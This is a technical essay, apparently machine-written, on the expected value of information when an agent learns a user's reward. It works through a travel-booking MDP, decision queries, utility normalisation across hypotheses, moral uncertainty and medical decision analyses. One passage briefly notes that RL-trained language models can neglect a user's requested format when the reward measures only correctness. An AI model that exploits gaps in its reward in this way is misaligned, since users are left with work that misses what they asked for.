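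An agent can also choose at random between policies, which mixes their frequencies. As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the frequencies that an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are the frequencies of policies with one fixed action per state. Value is linear in the frequencies, so at least one corner has the highest value. The agent can find it by linear programming, without checking all 59,049 policies. It can then recover the policy as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same frequencies to measure a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy under a given reward.

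### The shape of the optimal value

The optimal value for a reward function is the highest value that any policy achieves. In the example it is

V*(f, b) = max(0, f − 12, f − 0.2b)

Each term is the value of one policy and is linear in the parameters. The maximum of several linear functions is convex and piecewise linear, so its graph is made of flat pieces joined at creases that bend upward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that the optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward for MDPs in general. One corollary in the thesis calls the optimal value concave, but the inequality used to derive that corollary describes a convex function.

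Each facet covers the rewards for which one policy is best. The train is best when f is below both 12 and 0.2b. Flying with the hotel as a fallback is best when f is above 12 and b is above 60. Flying with the bus as a fallback is best when b is below 60 and f is above 0.2b. The three facets meet where f = 12 and b = 60.

These regions are always convex, so a policy that is best at two points is also best everywhere on the straight line between them. This makes the two ends of a tornado bar more informative than usual, because a policy that is best at both ends of a parameter's range, with the other parameters at their means, is best throughout the range.

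### The value of learning the whole reward

As in a single decision, an agent that must act without asking can replace the reward parameters θ with their means θ̄, because the value of a policy is linear in them. The EVPI is therefore

EVPI = E[ V*(θ) ] − V*(θ̄)

This holds even if the parameters are correlated. In the example, the mean parameters are f = 10 and b = 70. Flying is then £2 worse than the train with the hotel as a fallback and £4 worse with the bus, so the agent books the train. There are four equally likely kinds of user:

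| f | b | Best policy | Value relative to the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | Fly, bus if stranded | £1 |
| 15 | 20 | Fly, bus if stranded | £11 |
| 5 | 120 | Train | 0 |
| 15 | 120 | Fly, hotel if stranded | £3 |

The average is £3.75. The agent expects 0 without asking, so the EVPI is £3.75.

Turner defines the "value of reward information" by the same formula, with the reward of each state as the unknown, but leaves open when it is small. The facets partly answer this. The value is zero if the best policy for the mean reward is also best for every reward the prior allows, and positive if the prior gives some probability to rewards for which another policy is strictly better.

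To calculate the average optimal value exactly, the agent would have to find every region and integrate over it, which Turner notes may be difficult. It is easier to sample reward functions from the prior, solve the MDP for each one and average the optimal values. For rewards between 0 and 1, Turner's error bound implies that 738 samples are enough to estimate the average optimal value per step to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many states there are. The error in the total value is larger by a factor of about 1 / (1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. The agent can usually get a less noisy estimate of the EVPI by calculating the regret of the policy it would follow now for each sample and averaging these regrets.

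### The value of learning one parameter

If the parameters are independent, learning θᵢ leaves the means of the others unchanged. The agent should then follow the best policy for the true θᵢ and the other means, which gives

EVPPI(θᵢ) = E[ V*(θᵢ, others at their means) ] − V*(θ̄)

where the average runs over θᵢ alone. The agent sweeps θᵢ across its range, solves the MDP again at each value and weights the results by the prior. It needs no inner loop of samples. The sweep resembles a tornado diagram, except that the agent chooses a new policy at each value and takes the probabilities into account.

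With f at its mean of 10, the agent books the flight if it learns that b is 20, and expects to do £6 better than by taking the train. If it learns that b is 120, it books the train. The EVPPI of b is therefore 0.5 × £6 = £3. With b at its mean of 70, the agent books the flight only if it learns that f is 15. It then expects to gain £3, so the EVPPI of f is £1.50.

The agent should therefore ask about the night bus first, even though it currently plans to take the train. An agent that considered only the states its current policy visits would miss this question. Visitation frequencies can still help the agent choose questions, as they do in Regan and Boutilier's simulations, if it also considers the policies that might replace its current one.

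The EVPPI depends on the shape of the prior as well as its range. If b were spread evenly between 20 and 120, its EVPPI would fall from £3 to 90p, because flying would beat the train only when b was below 50, and usually by much less than £6.

For a continuous parameter, the agent can find the creases exactly. It solves the MDP at both ends of the range, finds the point where the two policies have equal value, and solves the MDP again there. If a third policy does better at that point, the agent repeats the procedure on each side of it. Otherwise, the point is a crease. If k policies are optimal across the range, finding all the creases requires solving the MDP about 2k times.

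### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume a reward that is linear in its parameters. Suppose instead that the cost of the bus is the square of a parameter q, which is equally likely to be 4 or 10, and that f is 10. At the mean of q, which is 7, the bus costs £49, and flying with the bus as a fallback looks 20p better than the train. But the mean cost of the bus is £58, and at that cost the train is £1.60 better. The agent can avoid this error by averaging the reward rather than q, because value is still linear in the reward.

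The one-parameter sweep is not valid when parameters are correlated. Suppose that everyone with f = 15 has b = 20 and everyone with f = 5 has b = 120. Learning f now reveals b as well, so the EVPPI of f is 0.5 × 11 = £5.50, but the sweep would still give £1.50. The agent must instead set b to its mean given each value of f. Uncertain dynamics cause a different problem. Visitation frequencies are generally not linear in the transition probabilities, so the agent cannot simply replace those probabilities with their means.

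The formulas also assume that the agent learns nothing after it starts to act. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that starts to act before it knows its true reward and learns it later. The agent's best policy balances the average reward against how well the agent will be able to do once it knows the true reward.

In the example, an agent that can message the user after a missed connection should book the flight. It will choose the fallback the user minds less, which costs £20 or £60 depending on b, or £40 on average. The flight is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = £2 more than the train, but it would be worth £2 less if the agent could not ask later. Learning b before booking would raise the expected value to £3, only £1 more than asking later. Asking later also disturbs the user on only one trip in five. For agents that can ask as they go, the standard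 formulas overstate the benefit of asking everything at the start.

### When a small change in reward changes the policy

An agent that has solved its MDP may not need a new policy after a small correction to the reward. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The action gap in a state is the difference in Q* between the best action and the second best.

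If no reward changes by more than ε, no Q* changes by more than ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, builds on this standard result. In the worst case the best action loses the full amount and its rival gains it, so the gap shrinks by twice the change in Q*, as Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026) note in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*. The policy therefore stays optimal if

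2ε / (1 − γ) < the smallest action gap

*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) studies the effect of adding a penalty to the reward. The factor of 2 isn't needed here, because a penalty can lower the value of the best action but can't raise the value of its rival. In the paper's one-step example, one action has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.386β, where β is the penalty's weight, and the other has no reward or penalty. The best action switches at β = 0.721, exactly where the guarantee ends.

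The guarantee is usually far more conservative than necessary. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest gap of £1, it covers changes of less than half a penny per step. In the two-step trip, the smallest gap is £2 and the guarantee covers changes of less than 50p, yet b can fall by £20, from £70 to £50, before the agent should stop booking the train. This is because the guarantee allows for the worst possible change at every step, while b matters only after a missed connection.

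The smallest gap can also come from a state that the agent never reaches. If b falls to 60, the hotel and the bus become equally good and the smallest gap is zero, but the agent still books the train. Zhang and colleagues note that one can take the smallest gap over only the states that matter, such as those the policy visits. To judge what information is worth, the agent must also include the states that rival policies would visit.

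*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) describes an optimal policy as a division of the states into regions, each with its own best action. When there are many states, the small gaps tend to lie along the boundaries between these regions. For example, the rule "fly if the fare is under £90" has one boundary, at £90. A small change in reward might move it to £88, which would change the decision only for fares between £88 and £90.

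At an exact tie, there is no gap to keep the policy stable, and Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make the agent switch from one action to another. To prove this, Xu raises the Q* of one tied action by ε, leaves the values of the other tied actions unchanged, and calculates which reward function would produce these values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε. Choosing at random among the tied actions does not prevent a jump in the policy. With two tied actions, the change in reward raises the probability of the favoured one from one half to one.

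A jump in the policy need not cause a large loss. At a tie both actions have the same value, so just past the tie an agent that picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. The limit on changes in Q* also limits the EVPI. If D is the largest difference between a true reward and its mean, the EVPI cannot exceed the average of D divided by 1 − γ. Near a tie, the decision can therefore be very likely to change even though the change is worth little, as happened with the taste for early arrival.

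This reasoning depends on the reward function being complete. Xu considers language models trained by reinforcement learning, for which many different answers can earn the same reward. If the reward measures only correctness, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it follows the requested format. The user may care a great deal about the format, and a small bonus for getting it right is enough to change the model's behaviour. An EVPPI calculation would not reveal the problem, because the model of the reward has no parameter for format.

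Xu also shows that adding a bonus for randomness to the reward can prevent jumps, because the agent then chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with Q*. However, the agent will sometimes pick an action with a lower Q*. In the original booking, where the flight led by £4, an agent that weights each option by exp(value / £2) would book the train 12% of the time and lose an average of 48p per booking.

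### The best question with a given number of answers

An agent need not ask about parameters at all. It can describe some of the things it might do and ask the user to choose. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, compare this kind of question with every other. They call "which of these k decisions is best?" a decision query, where a decision can be a single action or a whole policy. They prove that no question with k possible answers has a higher EVSI than the best decision query with k answers. This holds for any prior and any finite set of decisions. The proof improves an arbitrary question step by step:

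1. Take any question with k possible answers. After each answer the agent would make some decision, which gives a list of up to k decisions.
2. Replace the question with "which decision on this list is best for you?"
3. The original question would have led the agent to some decision on the list. The new one leads it to the best decision on the list for that user, so no user does worse.
4. Since no user does worse, the average cannot be lower.

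In the original booking, replacing the question about early arrival with "flight or train?" raises the value of asking from £1 to £4.10. The new question includes both bookings because the answer about early arrival can lead to either one. Its value equals the EVPPI of h, because the users who prefer the train are exactly those who strongly dislike flying. It also equals the EVPI, because an agent with two options needs to know only which is better.

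For the trip with a connection, the best question with two answers is worth £3. The agent could ask "train, or flight with the bus as a fallback?", or it could ask about b, which has only two possible values. To gain the full £3.75 from one question, the agent has to offer all three policies as answers.

Finding the best decision query can take a lot of computation, because the 59,049 policies of the small MDP form about 1.7 billion pairs. Cohn and colleagues recommend a greedy method from earlier work by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier, which builds the list one decision at a time. They guarantee that the resulting query has at least 63% of the best query's value for any k, and at least 75% for k = 2.

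### Several questions in a row

The result does not extend to a series of decision queries. Cohn and colleagues give a counterexample with four decisions, which the user might rank in any order. Two questions with two possible answers each can identify the best of the four, because there are four combinations of answers. But a decision query that compares two decisions rules out only one of them, so two candidates remain after two queries.

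They solve this by asking about sets of decisions. The agent first asks whether the best decision is in {A, B} or {C, D}, then asks the user to compare the two decisions in the chosen set. Cohn and colleagues prove that a series of such questions can match any other series with the same number of questions and answers per question. A series of n questions with k answers each is equivalent to one question with kⁿ answers. The theorem for single questions reduces this to a choice among kⁿ decisions. The agent can split those decisions into k sets, then keep splitting the chosen set until one decision is left.

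When a user might rank 16 decisions in any order, four questions about sets are enough to find their favourite, while pairwise comparisons take 15. But the user has to work out which set contains their favourite, and Cohn and colleagues expect people to find this hard unless the sets match familiar categories. For example, "By rail or by air?" would be easier to answer than a question about two arbitrary collections of itineraries.

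Myopic query selection, which chooses each question as if it were the last, can go wrong before it asks the first question. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the system hasn't been told which two. It can choose a safe decision worth about 0.75 or one of six risky decisions, one for each neighbouring pair. Each risky decision leads to either outcome in its pair with equal chance.

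If the system learns that the user likes outcome 1, two pairs are still possible. The best risky decision is then worth about 0.725, so the safe one remains better. No question about a single outcome can change the decision on its own, so a myopic system that can ask only such questions asks nothing. A second question would have identified the pair and raised the value to 0.95.

Each outcome's value has an EVPPI of zero here. A decision query has positive value, even if it is the only question. Suppose the system asks whether the user prefers the first risky decision or the safe one. One user in six prefers the risky one and gains 0.2, so the question is worth 0.033, more than the 0.02 that Boutilier's example subtracts for each question. However, Boutilier also assumes that 3% of answers are wrong, which reduces the question's value to 0.019, just below 0.02.

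Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole conversation. The system treats questions as actions in a decision process whose hidden state is the user's preferences, so the value it gives a question can include making later questions useful. In Boutilier's experiments this led to worthwhile sequences of questions, but the system had to approximate the value of each one. It sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to decide.

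### From decisions back to parameters

Cohn, Singh and Durfee's theorem assumes that users answer decision queries without error, however complicated the decisions. Choosing between a flight and a train is simple enough, but two policies for managing a year of travel could differ in dozens of situations, and the user would have to imagine them all. In that case, a question about a single preference may get a more reliable answer.

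Modest differences in reliability can change which question is better. In the original booking, the question about disliking flying is worth £2.88 if 10% of answers are wrong. "Flight or train?" separates users in the same way, but it is worth only £1.66 if 20% of answers are wrong. Only experiments with people can establish how often they answer each question wrongly.

The theorem also counts only the benefit to the present decision. A user who chooses a flight that is £50 cheaper than the train tells the agent little about what they would want on another route. But an answer about their attitude to flying could improve many later bookings.

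*Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) describes wishful query projection, a method for choosing among the questions a user can answer. The agent first finds the decision query it would ask if it could ask anything, then picks the available question that should leave the least uncertainty about the answer to that query. Cohn finds that this method selects nearly optimal questions when the available questions cover a balanced range and some are highly valuable.

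In the original booking, the ideal query is "flight or train?" The agent asks about h because learning h answers that query completely, while learning s or M leaves the probability of "train" at 10%. Cohn contrasts this approach with the common shortcut of reducing overall uncertainty, which can waste questions on facts that hardly affect the decision. Here, an agent using that shortcut would ask about M or s, because each has two equally likely values and learning either removes one bit of uncertainty. Learning h removes only 0.47 bits.

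## The problem of a common scale when the values themselves are uncertain

So far, every question's value has been in pounds, which assumes that a pound of benefit means the same whatever the user turns out to want. This assumption is usually safe in a medical decision, because a doctor may not know how likely a drug is to work, but the same utility function measures the benefit either way. When the reward itself is uncertain, each hypothesis about the user is a different utility function, so the EVPPI averages gains measured by different functions.

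MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the ordinary case with an ice-cream seller who can reserve a beach stall for $10. The seller will take in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and thinks the two equally likely. A perfect forecast is worth $5, because half the time it saves the $10 fee. If every amount were ten times larger, the forecast would be worth $50 and the seller would make the same decision. Rescaling is harmless here because the same factor applies whether it is sunny or rainy.

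Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the choices it represents, including choices between gambles. When rewards are uncertain, we can rescale one hypothesis about them in this way and leave the others alone. The constant cancels when the agent compares options, but the multiplier does not.

### Rescaling one hypothesis in the travel example

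In the original booking, the flight leads by £9 on average for the nine in ten users who like flying and trails by £41 for the one in ten who dislike it. Multiplying every reward under the second hypothesis by five doesn't change any choice these users would make, but the flight now trails by 205 for them. Its expected lead falls from 4 to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 205 = −12.4, so the agent books the train by default. An agent that learns h still expects to gain 8.1 over the train, but without asking it now expects to gain 0, so the EVPPI of h rises from 4.1 to 8.1.

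For a general multiplier k, the flight's expected lead is 8.1 − 4.1k, which reaches zero when k is about 1.98.

| Multiplier k | Flight's expected lead | Default booking | EVPPI of h | EVPPI of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.05 | Flight | 2.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.00 | Flight | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.10 | Train | 8.10 | 3.25 |
| 5 | −12.40 | Train | 8.10 | 0 |

The cost of asking also changes. If answering takes effort that the user values at 50p, that effort counts five times as much for users who dislike flying, so the average cost becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.70.

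In this table h is always the better question, but the choice of scale can also reverse which question is better. In the variant where nine in ten users mildly dislike flying and one in ten loves it, asking about early arrival was worth £1 and asking about flying was worth 90p. Doubling the scale for those who love flying reduces the value of asking about early arrival to zero and leaves the value of asking about flying at 90p.

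Rescaling cannot change whether the EVPI is zero, because that depends only on whether one option is best under every hypothesis. An agent therefore doesn't need a common scale to determine that it has nothing to ask, but it does need one to decide which question to ask or how much effort to demand.

### Fixing the best and worst outcomes

A common remedy is to give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) does this for a decision-maker whose utility for money is partly unknown. Every candidate utility function never falls as the amount of money grows, so the worst and best outcomes are the same for all of them.

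Travellers might similarly agree that taking the train is better than not going. Setting "no trip" to 0 and "trip by train" to 1 divides each user's figures by M, the trip's value to that user. If M is independent of h, this affects both groups equally and the agent still books the flight. But suppose the users who dislike flying value the trip at £200 and the rest value it at £600. Dividing by M then gives the dislike of flying three times as much weight as before, and the agent books the train. The method assumes that the trip matters equally to everyone, which is false here if pounds are a fair measure.

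The method becomes cruder when the hypotheses disagree about which outcome is best. If the ends of the scale are the better and the worse of the two bookings, every user's preferred booking scores 1 and the other scores 0. The agent then only counts how many users prefer each booking, so the flight wins by nine to one, however much the minority would suffer on it.

### Equal variance and related methods

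Another approach rescales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the options. MacAskill has defended a version called variance voting for moral theories that offer no common unit. Michael Aird's *Introduction to moral uncertainty* explains that the aim is to give equally likely theories equal influence. Its example compares total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person. If the two are calibrated to agree about worlds with a single inhabitant, the total view decides almost every question about population, but if they are calibrated to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view decides almost every real question.

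With two options, equal variance again amounts to counting votes, but with more, the result depends on which other options are available. For example, we can ignore the preference for early arrival and add an overnight coach, which is £100 worse than the train for people who like flying and £20 worse for people who dislike it, many of whom are used to long road journeys. The standard deviation of the three values is now £49.40 for the first group and £16.74 for the second, so the method gives each pound of the second group's loss almost three times the weight. Adding the coach therefore makes the agent switch from the flight to the train, even though nobody would choose the coach.

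One way to avoid this is to measure the variance over a fixed list of outcomes. *VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay on the standard axioms of utility, suggests fixing the mean and variance over certain outcomes rather than the value of a dollar. But someone has to choose the list, and a list of mostly air journeys will give different weights from a list of mostly meals.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* discusses mean-max normalisation, which rescales every utility function so that the gap between its best policy and a random policy is the same size. It notes that "random policy" isn't well defined. The trip with a connection shows why. For a user with f = 5 and b = 20, the three policies are worth £0, −£7 and £1. Choosing among them at random is worth −£2 on average, which is £3 below the best policy. Choosing at random at each step, first between train and flight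 and then between hotel and bus, is worth −£1.50 on average, which is £2.50 below it.

### Money and time

Measuring everything in money avoids these difficulties, and Boutilier's earlier paper on elicitation suggested it to readers who doubted that utilities share a unit. Using money makes the hypotheses comparable by assuming that a pound matters equally under all of them, and it gives the agent a figure to compare with the cost of a question. However, a poor traveller and a rich one who would each pay £41 to avoid a flight may not dislike flying equally.

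Time is as natural a unit as money for a travel agent, but using it can lead to the opposite booking. Suppose the people who dislike flying are leisure travellers who value an hour at £4.57, and the others are commuters who value it at £10.01, as in the British figures. Avoiding the flight is then worth 41 / 4.57 = 8.97 hours to someone who dislikes flying, and taking it is worth 9 / 10.01 = 0.90 hours to someone who doesn't. The flight is still better by £4 on average, but when values are measured in hours, the train is better by 0.1 × 8.97 − 0.9 × 0.90, or about five minutes.

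Both calculations describe the same people correctly, but they differ in whether they count a pound or an hour equally for everyone. Money is the better scale when users will bear the cost themselves and have similar incomes. When incomes differ widely, it gives the most weight to the users who can pay most.

### What it takes to average over utility functions

Boutilier (2003) addresses this problem in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*. "Expected expected utility" is the average over outcomes and utility functions that the agent has been maximising. Boutilier finds that the decisions this produces are sensitive to how one represents each utility function, and looks to the axioms of decision theory for conditions under which the average leads to sensible choices.

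The standard gamble, a common elicitation question, helps to show what any such condition has to supply:

1. Pick two outcomes, one good and one bad, that every hypothesis ranks in the same order.
2. For any outcome in between, each hypothesis implies a probability q at which the user would be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble, with probability q of the good outcome and 1 − q of the bad one.
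3. Replace the outcome with that gamble. An agent unsure of the hypothesis then faces the good outcome with a probability equal to the average of q.
4. Choose the option with the highest overall probability of the good outcome.

The difficulty is that step 3 treats a 10% chance of the good outcome as equally valuable whichever hypothesis is true. Choices can reveal q for each kind of user, but no choice by one user can show that the gap between the good and the bad outcome matters as much to that user as to a different one. The axioms justify averaging once somebody has made this judgement, but the judgement doesn't follow from them. When an agent serves many people, it is a judgement about fairness between them, and the arithmetic is the same when the agent serves one person of unknown type.

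### The value of moral information

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how people should act if they are unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues recommend averaging the strength of the reasons for choosing an option (its "choiceworthiness") over the theories one finds credible, at least when the theories are comparable. They then apply the value-of-information formula to moral questions.

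In their main example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. Every $100 buys one year of healthy human life through a malaria charity, or a year of cage-free life for 3,800 hens through a campaign against cages. The leader is 99% sure that hens' conditions have no moral value, and gives a 1% probability to the view that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The malaria grant is worth 100,000 healthy human years. The hen campaign is worth 3.8 million if hens' conditions matter, and 38,000 on average, so the leader should fund the malaria charity. Learning the truth has a 1% chance of redirecting the money, for a gain of 3.7 million years. The information is thus worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. If the research must be funded from the same $10 million, the leader should be willing to spend up to 27% of it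 on finding out.

Moral enquiry doesn't produce certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues repeat the calculation for a review of the philosophical literature that reaches the right answer 90% of the time. The review's value falls to about $2.3 million. It is about $300,000 at 75% reliability and zero below about 73%, where even a verdict in favour of the hens would leave the malaria grant ahead. The costs in their example are realistic, but they made up the probabilities.

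Their other example is Sophie, a student who could save 100 lives as a charity worker or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each. She is 95% confident in a partial view, on which benefits to her family matter 100 times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident in an impartial view, on which they matter equally. If a stranger's life counts as 1 on the partial view, the charity career is worth 100 and the legal career is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660. MacAskill and colleagues assume that benefits to her family have the same value on both views, so on the impartial view a stranger's life counts as 100 and the charity career is worth 10,000. The charity career's expected value is therefore 595, below the legal career's 660, and Sophie should become a lawyer unless she learns more. Perfect moral information is worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467, enough to justify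 spending a little over 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics.

That figure depends on what is held constant across the two views. Suppose instead that a stranger's life counts as 1 on both. On the impartial view, the charity career is then worth 100 and the legal career 6.6. Sophie still initially prefers law, and each view ranks the careers as before. But the information is now worth 0.05 × (100 − 6.6) = 4.67, a hundredth of the earlier figure, and justifies about three and a half months of study.

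MacAskill and colleagues demonstrate the same sensitivity with a man deciding whether to eat chicken. Ordinary morality, in their simplified version, values human welfare 10,000 times as highly as animal welfare. One can get from there to valuing both equally by raising the value of animal welfare or by lowering the value of human welfare. On their figures, he should choose the vegetarian meal if his credence in equality exceeds 0.9% in the first case, but only if it exceeds 98.9% in the second. If his credence is 10%, learning which view is true is worth 80 units in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

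They respond that these are different moral theories, and that a person may give some credence to each. An agent could likewise treat the scale as one more uncertain parameter, but a prior over the ratio between two scales is not enough. Suppose the multiplier in the booking is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If the agent holds the scale of those who like flying fixed, the average multiplier for those who dislike it is 3, and the train leads by 0.1 × 41 × 3 − 8.1 = 4.2. If it instead holds the scale of those who dislike flying fixed, the multiplier for those who like it is 1 or 0.2, which averages 0.6, and the flight leads by 8.1 × 0.6 − 4.1 = 0.76. The agent therefore also needs information about whose stakes are uncertain, the same distinction as that between raising the value of animals and lowering the value of humans.

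In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) argues that value can be compared across moral theories only in some cases. Where it can't be compared, information about what is valuable may have no definite value. Harris therefore concentrates on information about which risks to take. Comparison is easier there because people with different reasonable attitudes to risk can agree on what every certain outcome is worth and disagree only about gambles.

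Aird brings sensitivity analysis into the same field. *Moral uncertainty*, the overview of the series, sets out the aim of using the value of information to decide which moral or empirical questions to study, and how much time and money to spend on them. A companion post, *making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, argues that realistic decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty. In Aird's running example, Devon is choosing between a fish meal and a plant-based one. Devon gives 25% credence to a theory on which fish suffering matters a tenth as much as human suffering, and 75% to one on which it doesn't matter. The fish meal scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, and the plant-based meal scores 5 on both. Weighted by credence, the fish meal averages −15 and the plant-based meal 5, so Devon should choose the plant-based meal.

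Aird put ranges on the inputs in an online modelling tool and found that the recommended meal was most sensitive to how much suffering the meal causes, which is an empirical question. It was noticeably less sensitive to the moral weight of that suffering and to Devon's enjoyment of the meal. Aird was not yet sure how to interpret these results, and the model assumes that human pleasure has the same value on both theories. That assumption matters little for the choice, since the fish meal would become the better option only if the stakes on the first theory were less than about a sixth of their current size. The booking is much more sensitive, since it changes when the stakes for one group double. Calculating this threshold is an easy way to check any comparison between reward hypotheses.

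### When moral and factual information conflict

*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell, 2021) asks whether learning which theory is correct is always worthwhile, using uncertainty about how to weigh risk as the test case. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a fair coin for a mug worth 96. Expected utility theory values the gamble at 48. A risk-averse theory, which squares the probability of doing better than the worst result, values it at 0.5² × 96 = 24. Rita considers the two theories equally likely, and an oracle offers to tell her which is right before she chooses.

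Consulting the oracle means gambling if expected utility theory is correct and keeping the sticker if it isn't.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank the oracle below the gamble, so no method that follows their unanimous rankings can recommend the oracle. Russell concludes that *Moral Uncertainty*'s case for moral information, which assumes averaging, does not hold in general.

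The remedy is to assume that a theory is true whenever we use it to evaluate an option. If expected utility theory is true, the oracle leads to the gamble, worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is true, it leads to the sticker, worth 32. The average is 40, which beats both alternatives.

But an agent that adopts this remedy will sometimes turn down information it could have without giving anything up. In Russell's next example, Rico can take a certain 23 or a gamble that depends on two coins. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23 however the coins land. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it pays 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. This is worth 22 on the risk-averse theory, so Rico should take the certain 23. Now suppose he could see the first coin before deciding. The risk-averse value of the gamble would be 24 after heads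 and 32 after tails, so he would gamble either way. He can predict this, and he currently ranks the gamble below the certain 23, so he should refuse to look at the coin.

Russell proves that nobody can always value both normative and empirical information while taking seriously a theory that sometimes recommends avoiding empirical information. Russell does not settle which kind an agent should sometimes not value. Because of this proof, the guarantee that information never has a negative expected value no longer covers an agent that is unsure how much risk its user wants it to take. The proof does not affect an agent that is certain it should maximise an average and is unsure only how good the outcomes are.

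Another of Russell's theorems shows that someone who always values learning normative facts, including partial ones, must rank options by a sum with one term for each theory. Each term must rank the options in the same order as its theory, but it need not use the theory's own units. The theorem therefore requires a common scale but doesn't determine which one.

A designer can make the scale explicit by asking how common a dislike of flying would have to be before the agent should book the train by default. An answer of 18% corresponds to the original figures in pounds, and about 4% to the multiplier of five. This question is about how the agent should treat its users, so the designer can't answer it from the users' choices between trains and flights.

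### Incomplete preferences

All these methods assume that each user has one true utility function. This requires the user's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, the user prefers one or finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods, which lack a common measure, among four major challenges to expected utility theory. For example, a traveller may be unable to weigh a fear of flying against an afternoon with a friend, even after further thought.

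A set of utility functions can represent such a person, with one option better than another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose that s is 0 and that every h from −20 to +10 fits what the traveller cares about. The flight's lead then runs from −£16 to £14, and neither booking is better. This differs from indifference, because a £1 discount on the flight would make it the better option for an indifferent traveller, while this traveller would need a discount of more than £16.

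An agent that assumes complete preferences will interpret the set as uncertainty about a single number. If it treats all values of h in the range as equally likely, it calculates an average lead of −£1, books the train, and estimates the EVPI at £3.27. It would then pay to learn an exact value of h that doesn't exist. The useful information is where the range ends, because an answer that moved the whole range above or below zero would decide the booking.

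*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that learns a person's utility from their choices. People who compare answers to train a language model usually have to pick one and cannot reply that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the assistant, because the person may pick at random and choose differently another time. In the model they build on, an assistant has less reason to leave decisions to a person if it is too sure of what the person wants and believes the person to be irrational. They conclude that the assistant's model must allow for incomplete preferences.

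Some preferences give one concern absolute priority over another, such as obeying an instruction to shut down over finishing a task. No finite multiplier can place the two on a common scale. An EVPPI in pounds cannot represent the value of a question about the higher-priority concern, because any chance of serving that concern better outranks every gain in money.

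## Applied decision analyses in medicine, engineering and multi-attribute choice

Doctors and engineers usually avoid this problem of scale by counting every outcome in weeks of healthy life or in euros, so the measures can be compared directly on their decisions.

### Throat cancer: likely changes with small stakes

Felli and Hazen (1998) objected that measures based only on the likelihood of a decision change can greatly overstate a parameter's importance, because the payoff often changes very little when the decision does. They revisited three published medical problems to support their argument. The objection also applies to measures based on entropy, since a bit of uncertainty counts the same whether the mistake it prevents is trivial or fatal. Critchfield and Willard (1986), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Decision Trees Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, derived such measures from information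 theory and applied them to the choice between anticoagulant drugs and observation for a woman with a deep vein thrombosis early in pregnancy.

A year later, Felli and Hazen re-analysed a published decision about cancer of the pyriform sinus, a recess beside the voice box. The original analysts had compared surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival, a total that counts a week in poor health as less than a full week. The analysts then varied some of the parameters to see when another treatment would become best, and judged the choice sensitive to five of them:

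- the improvement in disease-free survival from combining radiation with surgery
- the risk of dying in surgery
- the chance of disease-free survival after surgery
- the quality of life after surgery
- the quality of life after radiation.

The last two are reward parameters. The original analysis counted a week after surgery as 0.7 of a healthy week and a week after radiation as 0.9.

Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain parameters probability distributions based on the ranges the original analysts thought plausible. Learning all of the parameters would be worth 6.07 weeks, or 5.6% of the 108 weeks. Learning any one of the five "sensitive" parameters would be worth less than 1.2%. The most valuable single parameter to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not flagged.

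These percentages can mislead, because a benefit common to every treatment lowers them without affecting the choice. It is better to compare the gain with the effort needed to get the information. Here the gain is 1.2% of 108 weeks, or nine days of healthy life, and even a small part of that would justify a ten-minute conversation about how a patient feels about the side effects. Felli and Hazen let the decision-maker judge how large a gain is significant.

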